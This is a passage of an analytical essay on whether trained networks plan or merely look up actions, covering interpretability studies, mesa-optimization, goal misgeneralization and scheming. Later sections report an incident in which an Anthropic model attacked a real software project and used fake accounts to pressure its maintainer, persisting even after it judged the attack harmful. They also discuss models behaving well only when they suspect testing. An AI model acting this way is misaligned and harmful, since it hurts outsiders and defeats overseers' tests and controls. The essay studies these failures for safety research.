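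The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the neuron's activity was consistent with the gate's output. They found about 536 assignments per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that passed every swap test. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different mappings to neurons. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, because they use different gates or assign the same gate to different neurons.

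As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Multiple circuits also appeared outside logic gates, with 3,209 in the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

These results don't show that a network could equally well be a table or a planner. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the competing explanations are small arrangements of gates. Explanations can also differ in detail but be the same on whether the network searches. For instance, two accounts of a maze-solving network might differ on whether it extends routes from the start or from the goal, but both might say that it compares routes. If every account that survives testing includes such a comparison,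 we don't have to choose among them to conclude that the network searches.

### What the remedies cost

The usual way to avoid Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would want from a test of the model. But they miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them this way, although they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Linear translations may also have learned part of the task themselves, since they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the right answer.

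One could instead allow complex translations but penalize them for their complexity. One would then have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given amount of extra complexity. Researchers who use probes face the same problem and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never solved it.

Geiger and colleagues emphasize generalization to new inputs. They accept even a convoluted translation as evidence of implementation in a minimal sense, because we can use it to control the system's output. But they don't think it explains much unless it also helps predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, we would expect the child to manage with up and down arrows too. The drawback is that the conclusion depends on which new cases someone tries, since a translation that works for new names might still fail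 for new kinds of sentences.

In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the competing explanations to one, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. They also consider requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal justification for any part it omits. This is more demanding, and nobody can list all the alternatives in a large network to check that only one remains. The least demanding option is to accept every explanation that lets us predict and control the network. But then we give up the claim that it runs one algorithm rather than another, and a mechanistic criterion for planning needs at least some claims of that kind.

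Researchers must also decide how much mismatch to tolerate between an algorithm and the network it is meant to explain. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception written into it would match the network exactly. Geiger and colleagues think the general algorithm, without the exception, may still be the better explanation, partly because it is simpler and partly because it lets us describe the exception as an error.

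### Training a classifier to recognize goals

Instead of starting with a particular algorithm, one could train a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from examples. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Their definition starts from policies. It asks how much more likely we are to get a policy π by drawing a random reward function and finding a good policy for it than by drawing a policy at random:

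G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

In the original corridor, a deterministic policy specifies a move in each of three states, so there are eight such policies, and a random draw picks each with probability ⅛. If we also draw random rewards for cells 1, 3 and 5, where runs can end, their six possible rankings are equally likely. Going right in all three states is the best policy only if cell 5 has the highest reward and cell 1 the lowest, which has probability ⅙. The planner and the table therefore both score ⅙ ÷ ⅛ = 4/3. If we settle ties by tossing a coin, six of the eight policies get this score. The other two score 0 because no ranking makes them best. One of them goes left at the start and right afterward, so it ends on cell 3, although its move on cell 4 makes sense only if cell 5 is worth more than cell 3.

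Nobody can go through every reward function in a larger environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate the score with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the score is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. In another version, only a few states or moves carry rewards, since earning such *sparse* rewards should require looking further ahead. They tested the method on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state, because goal-directed policies did so less often.

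For language models, Xu and Rivera classified internal activity instead of policies. They trained some copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on math problems using the prediction error for one random token in each text, and others using the error for every token. These were meant as counterparts of sparse and dense rewards. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart from their activity. When tested on models trained on a different set of math problems, it correctly ranked them by whether their training had used one token per text, ten tokens, or all of them. The models' activity evidently contains traces of how they were trained. Whether those traces relate to goals depends on the analogy with rewards, and there is no obvious reason why a model trained on one token per text should plan more than a model trained on all of them.

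Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside systems this way. One reason is *multiple realizability*: the same goal can take different forms in different systems. One corridor planner might store its goal as "cell 5" and another as "two cells to the right of the start". A classifier trained on planners of one design could easily miss the goal in the other. Their other reason is that goals depend partly on the surroundings. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Examining the mouse alone wouldn't reveal that its goal is cheese. Similarly, we can't tell from reading "cell 5" in a planner's memory whether there is a reward there. This affects how we should describe the goal, but we might still be able to find a search from internals alone.

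Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes may have been badly suited to the problem, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

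We can conclude little about planners from this. A linear classifier only determines which side of a boundary a point is on. It doesn't predict or compare the results of actions, and it has a goal only in the sense that someone trained it for a task. Its weights also determine everything it does. If the two tasks require different boundaries, we could identify a network's task by running it on points from each and seeing where it succeeds, so the weights would contain the answer even if a probe couldn't extract it. If the same boundary solves both tasks, the networks might be indistinguishable, but they would also behave alike.

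The result is more relevant to classifiers that have to work across separately trained networks. Xu and Rivera's language models all began as the same model, so their activity probably had much more in common. The Sokoban researchers trained each probe on one network's activity. Neither method requires a goal to look the same in every network.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

The corridor table seems to pass Biehl and Virgo's test for beliefs and optimal actions, even though it doesn't search. The test uses *partially observable* MDPs, in which a system receives only clues about the state. In one of their examples, the machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. The machine takes one action if m is below 0.1188 and another if m is higher. We can read m as the machine's probability that its environment is in the first of two hidden states. The rule that updates m after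 each input then agrees with Bayes' rule for a certain imagined environment, and the actions are optimal for certain rewards there. The test doesn't depend on the real environment, so a machine can pass even if the beliefs we attribute to it are false.

Such readings are generally not unique, as Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) had already pointed out in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. One of their machines counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. We can read the counts as beliefs about a coin that could have any bias. If every bias was equally likely at first, then after three heads and one tail the probability of another head is ⅔. But we can also read the same counts as beliefs about a coin that lands heads either ⅔ or ⅓ of the time. If those two biases were equally likely at first, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of the higher one, and the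 probability of another head is 0.6. The machine works the same way under both readings. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions, might favor one reading.

The possible readings are still limited. Every machine has a trivial reading, but many have no other. Requiring optimal actions narrows the readings further, though it leaves some ambiguity about goals. For example, the corridor table's actions are optimal both for reaching cell 5 and for getting as far to the right as possible. McGregor and colleagues accept the same kind of ambiguity in their framework and consider it a strength, because they think applying the intentional stance involves choices.

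### What a fixed translation settles

If we permit only translations that match each score to its own place in memory and read the number stored there as the score, then whether a program compares four scores has a definite answer. Anyone can check it by editing those four places and watching the moves. The planner passes this test, but the three-row and fifteen-row tables fail. The padded table also fails, because it has a single row number where the algorithm has four scores. For networks, permitting only rotations also gives definite answers, though they may differ from those we would get by matching individual neurons.

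One good reason to prefer a translation is that it carries over to new cases. Suppose we extend the corridor to seven cells and allow three moves. The planner now stores eight scores, and we can still read each one from the place where it stores the score for that sequence. To make the padded table match again, someone would have to add rows and rebuild its translation by working out the planner's choice for all 256 combinations of the eight scores. The account of the Sokoban network has some support of this kind, since the path-extending connections also worked on a much larger board after the researchers strengthened them.

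Even with a fixed translation, we still have to decide what to call a planner. The corridor program that records where random moves lead computes one value for going left and another for going right. Editing these values changes the program's move, so the program implements a comparison of two values. But it has no parts that match the scores of the four sequences. Two researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the program plans, and no further experiment would settle their disagreement.

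## Whether the difference matters for safety

Two systems that act alike in every situation they will ever meet do the same good and harm, even if one searches and the other looks up its actions. Shimi's argument from safety started from this premise, which neither Wentworth nor Ngo disputed. If the reward never leaves cell 5, someone who needs a program for the corridor can choose the planner or the table with equal confidence.

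But people rarely know every situation a system will meet. They test it in some and have to predict what it will do in others. They may also want to change the system or explain something it has already done. For these purposes, a difference in mechanism can matter even if it has not affected behavior so far.

### Search that nobody programmed

The best-known argument that mechanism matters is about systems that nobody designed to search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because only its designer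 did any searching. The corridor table isn't one either, since the planner that filled it in did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns a separate output for every input will never be an optimizer.

Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network's connections. It can produce a bundle of good heuristics or a network that runs a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*. A mesa-optimizer selects its actions by its own objective, separate from the objective, such as reward, that training uses to select the network. Nobody writes down the mesa-optimizer's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

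In their example, a network learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, a network that has learned to search for red things will navigate efficiently to the wrong place. A lookup table with rows only for the training mazes would have no entry for the new maze.

Why would training produce a search at all, when it could produce heuristics? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total effort of training and N the number of kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Let x be the effort that the network's own search can put into a single situation, and f(x) what it costs training to build that search. Each situation then benefits from

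(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training has to spread its effort over all N kinds of situation, whereas the search can spend everything on the one in front of it. Suppose that P is 1,000 and that a search worth 20 costs 400 to build:

| Kinds of situation | Effort per situation without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 320 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |

Preparing the answers in advance is better when there are two kinds of situation, but search is clearly better when there are a hundred. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and they expect other pressures on training. A preference for short programs should favor search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. A penalty on running time should favor stored answers. The ability to carry information from one step to the next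 should make search easier to learn, and the Sokoban network, which learned to plan without being programmed to, has this ability.

Search raises a safety concern because it can find routes that nobody stored or tested. Suppose engineers lock a laboratory's front door to keep a delivery robot out. If the robot retrieves its routes from a list, the engineers can check the list for other routes inside. If it searches a floor plan, it may come in through a loading dock that nobody thought to lock. *Agents are dangerous*, an essay on agent foundations, argues more generally that only the world model limits what a general-purpose search can optimize. This limit is somewhat reassuring, because a robot whose floor plan omits the loading dock won't plan a route through it. The essay adds that it is very unclear how far the point applies to systems that only approximate this structure.

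### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The red doors were a thought experiment, but similar failures soon appeared in trained agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named them. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one of the experiments. The agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it could no longer use.

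An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment can be worse than an incompetent one. It can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent agent usually does little.

These experiments don't confirm the story about inner search. In *CoinRun* (2023), for instance, the definition is entirely behavioral. The agent acts like a maximizer of some other reward R′ in both the training and test environments, but like a maximizer of the intended reward R only in training. Our three-row table fits this definition if R rewards finding the prize and R′ rewards reaching cell 5, because the table still leads to cell 5 when the prize moves to cell 1. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* formalizes goal-directedness with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which also uses no information about mechanism.

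*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, possibly after some tuning. This condition might exclude the table. The table would reach cell 1 only if two of its three rows were rewritten, and it is unclear whether that counts as tuning or as writing a new table.

Some remedies also work without knowledge of the mechanism. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires either training environments that aren't diverse enough or a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. In the corridor, moving the reward around during training would address both, whether the result was a planner or a fifteen-row table.

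Mechanism matters more when someone tries to fix a system by making it more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. Improving a poor world model should make the agent less clumsy in new environments, but if the reward model is also wrong, the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

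The corridor shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward has moved to cell 1 and someone has reversed the controls, but the planner doesn't know about either change. It chooses "right" twice to get to cell 5, ends up on cell 1, and collects the reward by accident. If we correct its world model but not its goal, it chooses "left" twice, reaches cell 5, and gets nothing. The three-row table also collects the reward by accident, but it has no world model to correct, so telling it about the controls would have no effect.

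### How far behavior in one environment predicts another

Even if we know what a system is trying to achieve and that it acts on a world model, we can often infer very little about how it will behave in new environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer under those assumptions.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. Nobody can observe a patient's type, only their blood pressure and whether the treatment works.

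| Type | Blood pressure | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes |
| 3 | low | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes |
| 5 | low | no | no |

The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works, so it prefers B, which helps 60% of patients, to A, which helps 40%. Then all the patients start taking a second drug that gives them high blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer now?

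For types 1 and 4, nothing has changed. The others used to have low blood pressure, and the data don't show how the treatments would work for them with high blood pressure. B could therefore help anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues describe one world model in which B helps 80% and A helps 20%, and another in which B helps 40% and A helps 80%. Both fit everything the AI has seen. An AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A, although nobody could have told the two AIs apart before the new drug arrived.

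An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than another treatment's worst possible result. Let p be the share of patients whose blood pressure was already high. Within that group, keep B working for everyone and A for half. B then helps at least p of all patients, while A helps at most p/2 + (1 − p). B is certain to look better to the AI if p is above ⅔. In the example p is 0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. Prediction is easier if the new situation resembles one that was already common.

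Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the AI in more environments narrows the range of possible behavior. They also prove that an observer can't rule out anything if the AI learns that something has changed but not how. All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. If the AI is really pursuing a stand-in, and the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to the measured result, then its behavior again allows no predictions outside the original environment. Richens and colleagues' theorem about recovering world models was more encouraging because the experimenter could give the agent many goals and watch how it responded, whereas here there is one goal and one environment.

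These limits hold for any cognitive architecture, as long as a world model and an objective correctly describe how the system chooses. A lookup table may not meet that condition, and then it can be much easier to predict. If we open up the medical AI and find a single stored instruction to prescribe B, with no input for the second drug, we know that it will go on prescribing B. If we find a planner instead, we would also have to find out what its world model predicts for people of types 2, 3 and 5 once their blood pressure is high.

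### Redirecting a search

Wentworth suggests a more hopeful reason to care about internal search. If a network contains a general-purpose search, researchers could look for where it represents the goal of that search, replace it with a goal of their own, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The network would then apply all its existing skill to the new goal.

We can redirect the corridor planner by changing one number, its goal. If we change the goal from cell 5 to cell 1, the planner goes left twice. The three-row table has no goal to replace, so we would have to work out which entries to change. We can send the fifteen-row table to any cell that a two-move run can end on by giving it a false report of where the reward is, which looks a lot like redirecting a search. But we can't make it end on cell 3 by way of cell 2, because the table doesn't store that route for any position of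 the reward.

A trained network may not have anything as convenient as the planner's number. *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, distinguishes *clean* from *messy* goal-directedness. A clean system has something like a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a messy system, goals emerge from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to separate what the system wants from what it believes and what it can do. Carlsmith considers it a very open question how cleanly future systems will separate the three.

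To show what a mixture might look like, Carlsmith imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work for its own sake. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would slow him down and distract him. Bob has a good reason to do the job well, but he still can't apply all of his abilities to it. If a network is like Bob, writing a new goal into it may give disappointing results.

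The Sokoban experiments don't show whether redirection would work. Bush and colleagues changed the route a network took to solve a level, but they didn't change the target squares on the board, which set the goal. A clean goal slot would also be risky, because if researchers can redirect all of a system's abilities with a small edit, a small change during further training could do the same by accident.

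### Danger without an inner search

Some people doubt that the danger comes from a search inside the system. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical language model that has no wants, keeps no memory between answers and can't plan for longer than a few seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program. The program queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

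The owner in the story doesn't run the program, but the essay describes what could happen if they did. Copies of the model would start improving the program that calls them, keep whatever works, and eventually form a system that pursues paperclips with great skill. The model didn't have the goal of creating this system. It gave an effective answer, and setting up an agent is an effective way to get paperclips.

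Even a lookup table could give that answer to the paperclip question, if the answer happened to be stored in it. The table wouldn't search, but running its answer would start a process that generates options, tries them and builds on the results. Finding no search inside a model therefore doesn't rule out a search in the larger system that includes it. The story does require that each of the model's answers works and that someone runs them. The second condition is now fairly easy to meet, because people routinely connect language models to tools that execute their outputs.

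The essay is less convincing as an argument that agency hardly matters. One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* says that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definitions of the two. The essay's ending gives this objection some support, since the harm starts only after an agent exists, and the author thinks that agents will always be the most accessible means of doing harm on that scale. The story does show that a check on the model alone can come too early, before the agent exists.

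Carlsmith has a different reason for doubting that clean search is necessary. He compares messy goal-directedness to the sphex wasp's inflexible routine. Messiness is a matter of degree, and people are probably somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie when passing the jar without deciding to. A bond trader may do better with well-trained instincts than by reasoning about every trade, even though those instincts would fail in another market. For similar reasons, Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to stay somewhat messy. He doesn't find this reassuring, because people are messy too and still seek power.

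*Scheming*, in which a system behaves well in training because it has calculated that this will bring it power later, may be an exception. Carlsmith thinks it might require a somewhat cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A scheming system's good behavior can't be fully built in, because the system has to be ready to abandon it later.

A lookup table could behave well when watched and badly otherwise if one of its inputs indicated whether anyone was watching, with good actions stored in the rows for "watched" and bad actions in the rows for "unwatched". But someone would have to put the bad actions there deliberately, or they would have to arise by chance, because training that covers only the first set of rows doesn't affect the second. A planner with the wrong goal could arrive at the same behavior by itself, by working out the consequences of being caught.

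These arguments make it risky to treat confirmed search as the mark of a dangerous system. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this problem in a footnote, where they say that their real concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Their definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. It is debatable whether even the Sokoban network does this, because a route is selected by suppressing competing routes, not by getting a higher score. The corridor program with stored predictions follows the reward when it moves, without simulating any routes. Most people would still worry about a large enough version of that program with a bad goal.

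### Replaying an incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

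During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise, so it may have attacked only because it didn't know the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation in October by replaying the incident without an internet connection.

On long tasks, the model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then had the model continue from the edited summary, 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether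 the attack was within the scope of the task.

The answers changed as expected. After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

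This has the form of an interventional test, like those that Kenton and colleagues use to detect agents. The experimenters changed what the model had been told about the consequences of an action and checked whether its policy adapted. The information evidently reached the model, since the model could use it to answer questions, but it had no measurable effect on the attack. We can therefore reject the simple explanation that the model weighed harm to a stranger against success at its task and attacked only because nobody had told it that the stranger was real.

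That still leaves several mechanisms. The model may have learned something like a habit of persisting with any approach already under way. It may compare different ways of getting the data but give no weight to what happens to outsiders. Or it may care somewhat about outsiders but reach whatever conclusion about them lets the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues favor something like the last explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects have one too. All the bad arguments they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model.

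Bias in one direction suggests that something other than the evidence is driving the answers. But the models often attacked without mentioning possible harm, so bad arguments about the maintainer can't fully explain their behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that they relied heavily on what the models wrote, which is hard to verify, and that they lacked information about training.

The gap between a model's answers and its actions doesn't identify a mechanism either. A lookup table could show the same apparent hypocrisy, because being asked a question and being in the middle of a task are different inputs. One row could hold "this would harm a real person" and another the next step of the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good behavior may have carried over better to questions than to long, difficult tasks. That hypothesis is about which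 inputs the training affected, so it could be true of a planner or of a collection of heuristics.

Researchers could narrow down the explanation by changing the summary again, to say that the attack can't help with the task or that there is now an easier, permitted way to get the data. A model that merely persists would continue the attack, whereas a model that compares means to an end should drop it. Results from another part of the study, which tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios, hint at the second pattern. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. When it stopped short, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. This suggests that it was sensitive to whether an attack would work, although here too the evidence is the model's own text.

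Newer Anthropic models did much better in those scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of its runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models also suspected far more often that their behavior was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether they are better behaved or better at noticing tests.

### When testing is enough

The replay showed that telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target is not an adequate safeguard, and nobody needed to know how the model works to learn this. Wider testing can answer many safety questions in the same way. If a system handles 1,000 situations without a failure, and the testers drew them at random from the situations it will face, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. The calculation is the same for a table, a planner or anything in between. For a system that handles a million requests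 a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 failures daily. The remedy is a larger test or closer monitoring, neither of which requires a theory of how the system chooses.

Restricting where a system operates can make testing more conclusive. With five possible corridors and three states in each, anyone can check all fifteen cases. Protections around a system may not depend on its mechanism either. After the incident, AISI improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests so that a model couldn't do harm even if it tried.

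Testing is much weaker evidence when the situations that matter differ from every available test. If a system behaves well only when it classifies its situation as a test, more tests may just produce more good behavior. More realistic tests would help, and so would monitoring the system in real use, though monitoring may reveal the problem only after it has done damage. If researchers could find and edit the network's representation of being tested, they could check beforehand whether the system's behavior depends on that representation. As with other representations, it would be hard to show that they had found the right one.

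We also need to know the mechanism to change a system's goal without retraining it, and to predict what the system will do with options it has never had, at least beyond the limits that Bellot and colleagues calculated. We may need it to explain an incident too. A system that was indifferent to a victim can act just as it would have if it had been mistaken about them, but the two faults may need different repairs. In some cases behavior can't provide the explanation even in principle. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't tell from a system's decisions whether it believes them to be fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

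Knowing that a system searches isn't enough for most of these purposes. Someone who knows only that the corridor program is a planner can expect it to cope with reversed controls if it is told about them. To predict where it will go when the reward moves, they also need to know whether its goal is the reward or cell 5.
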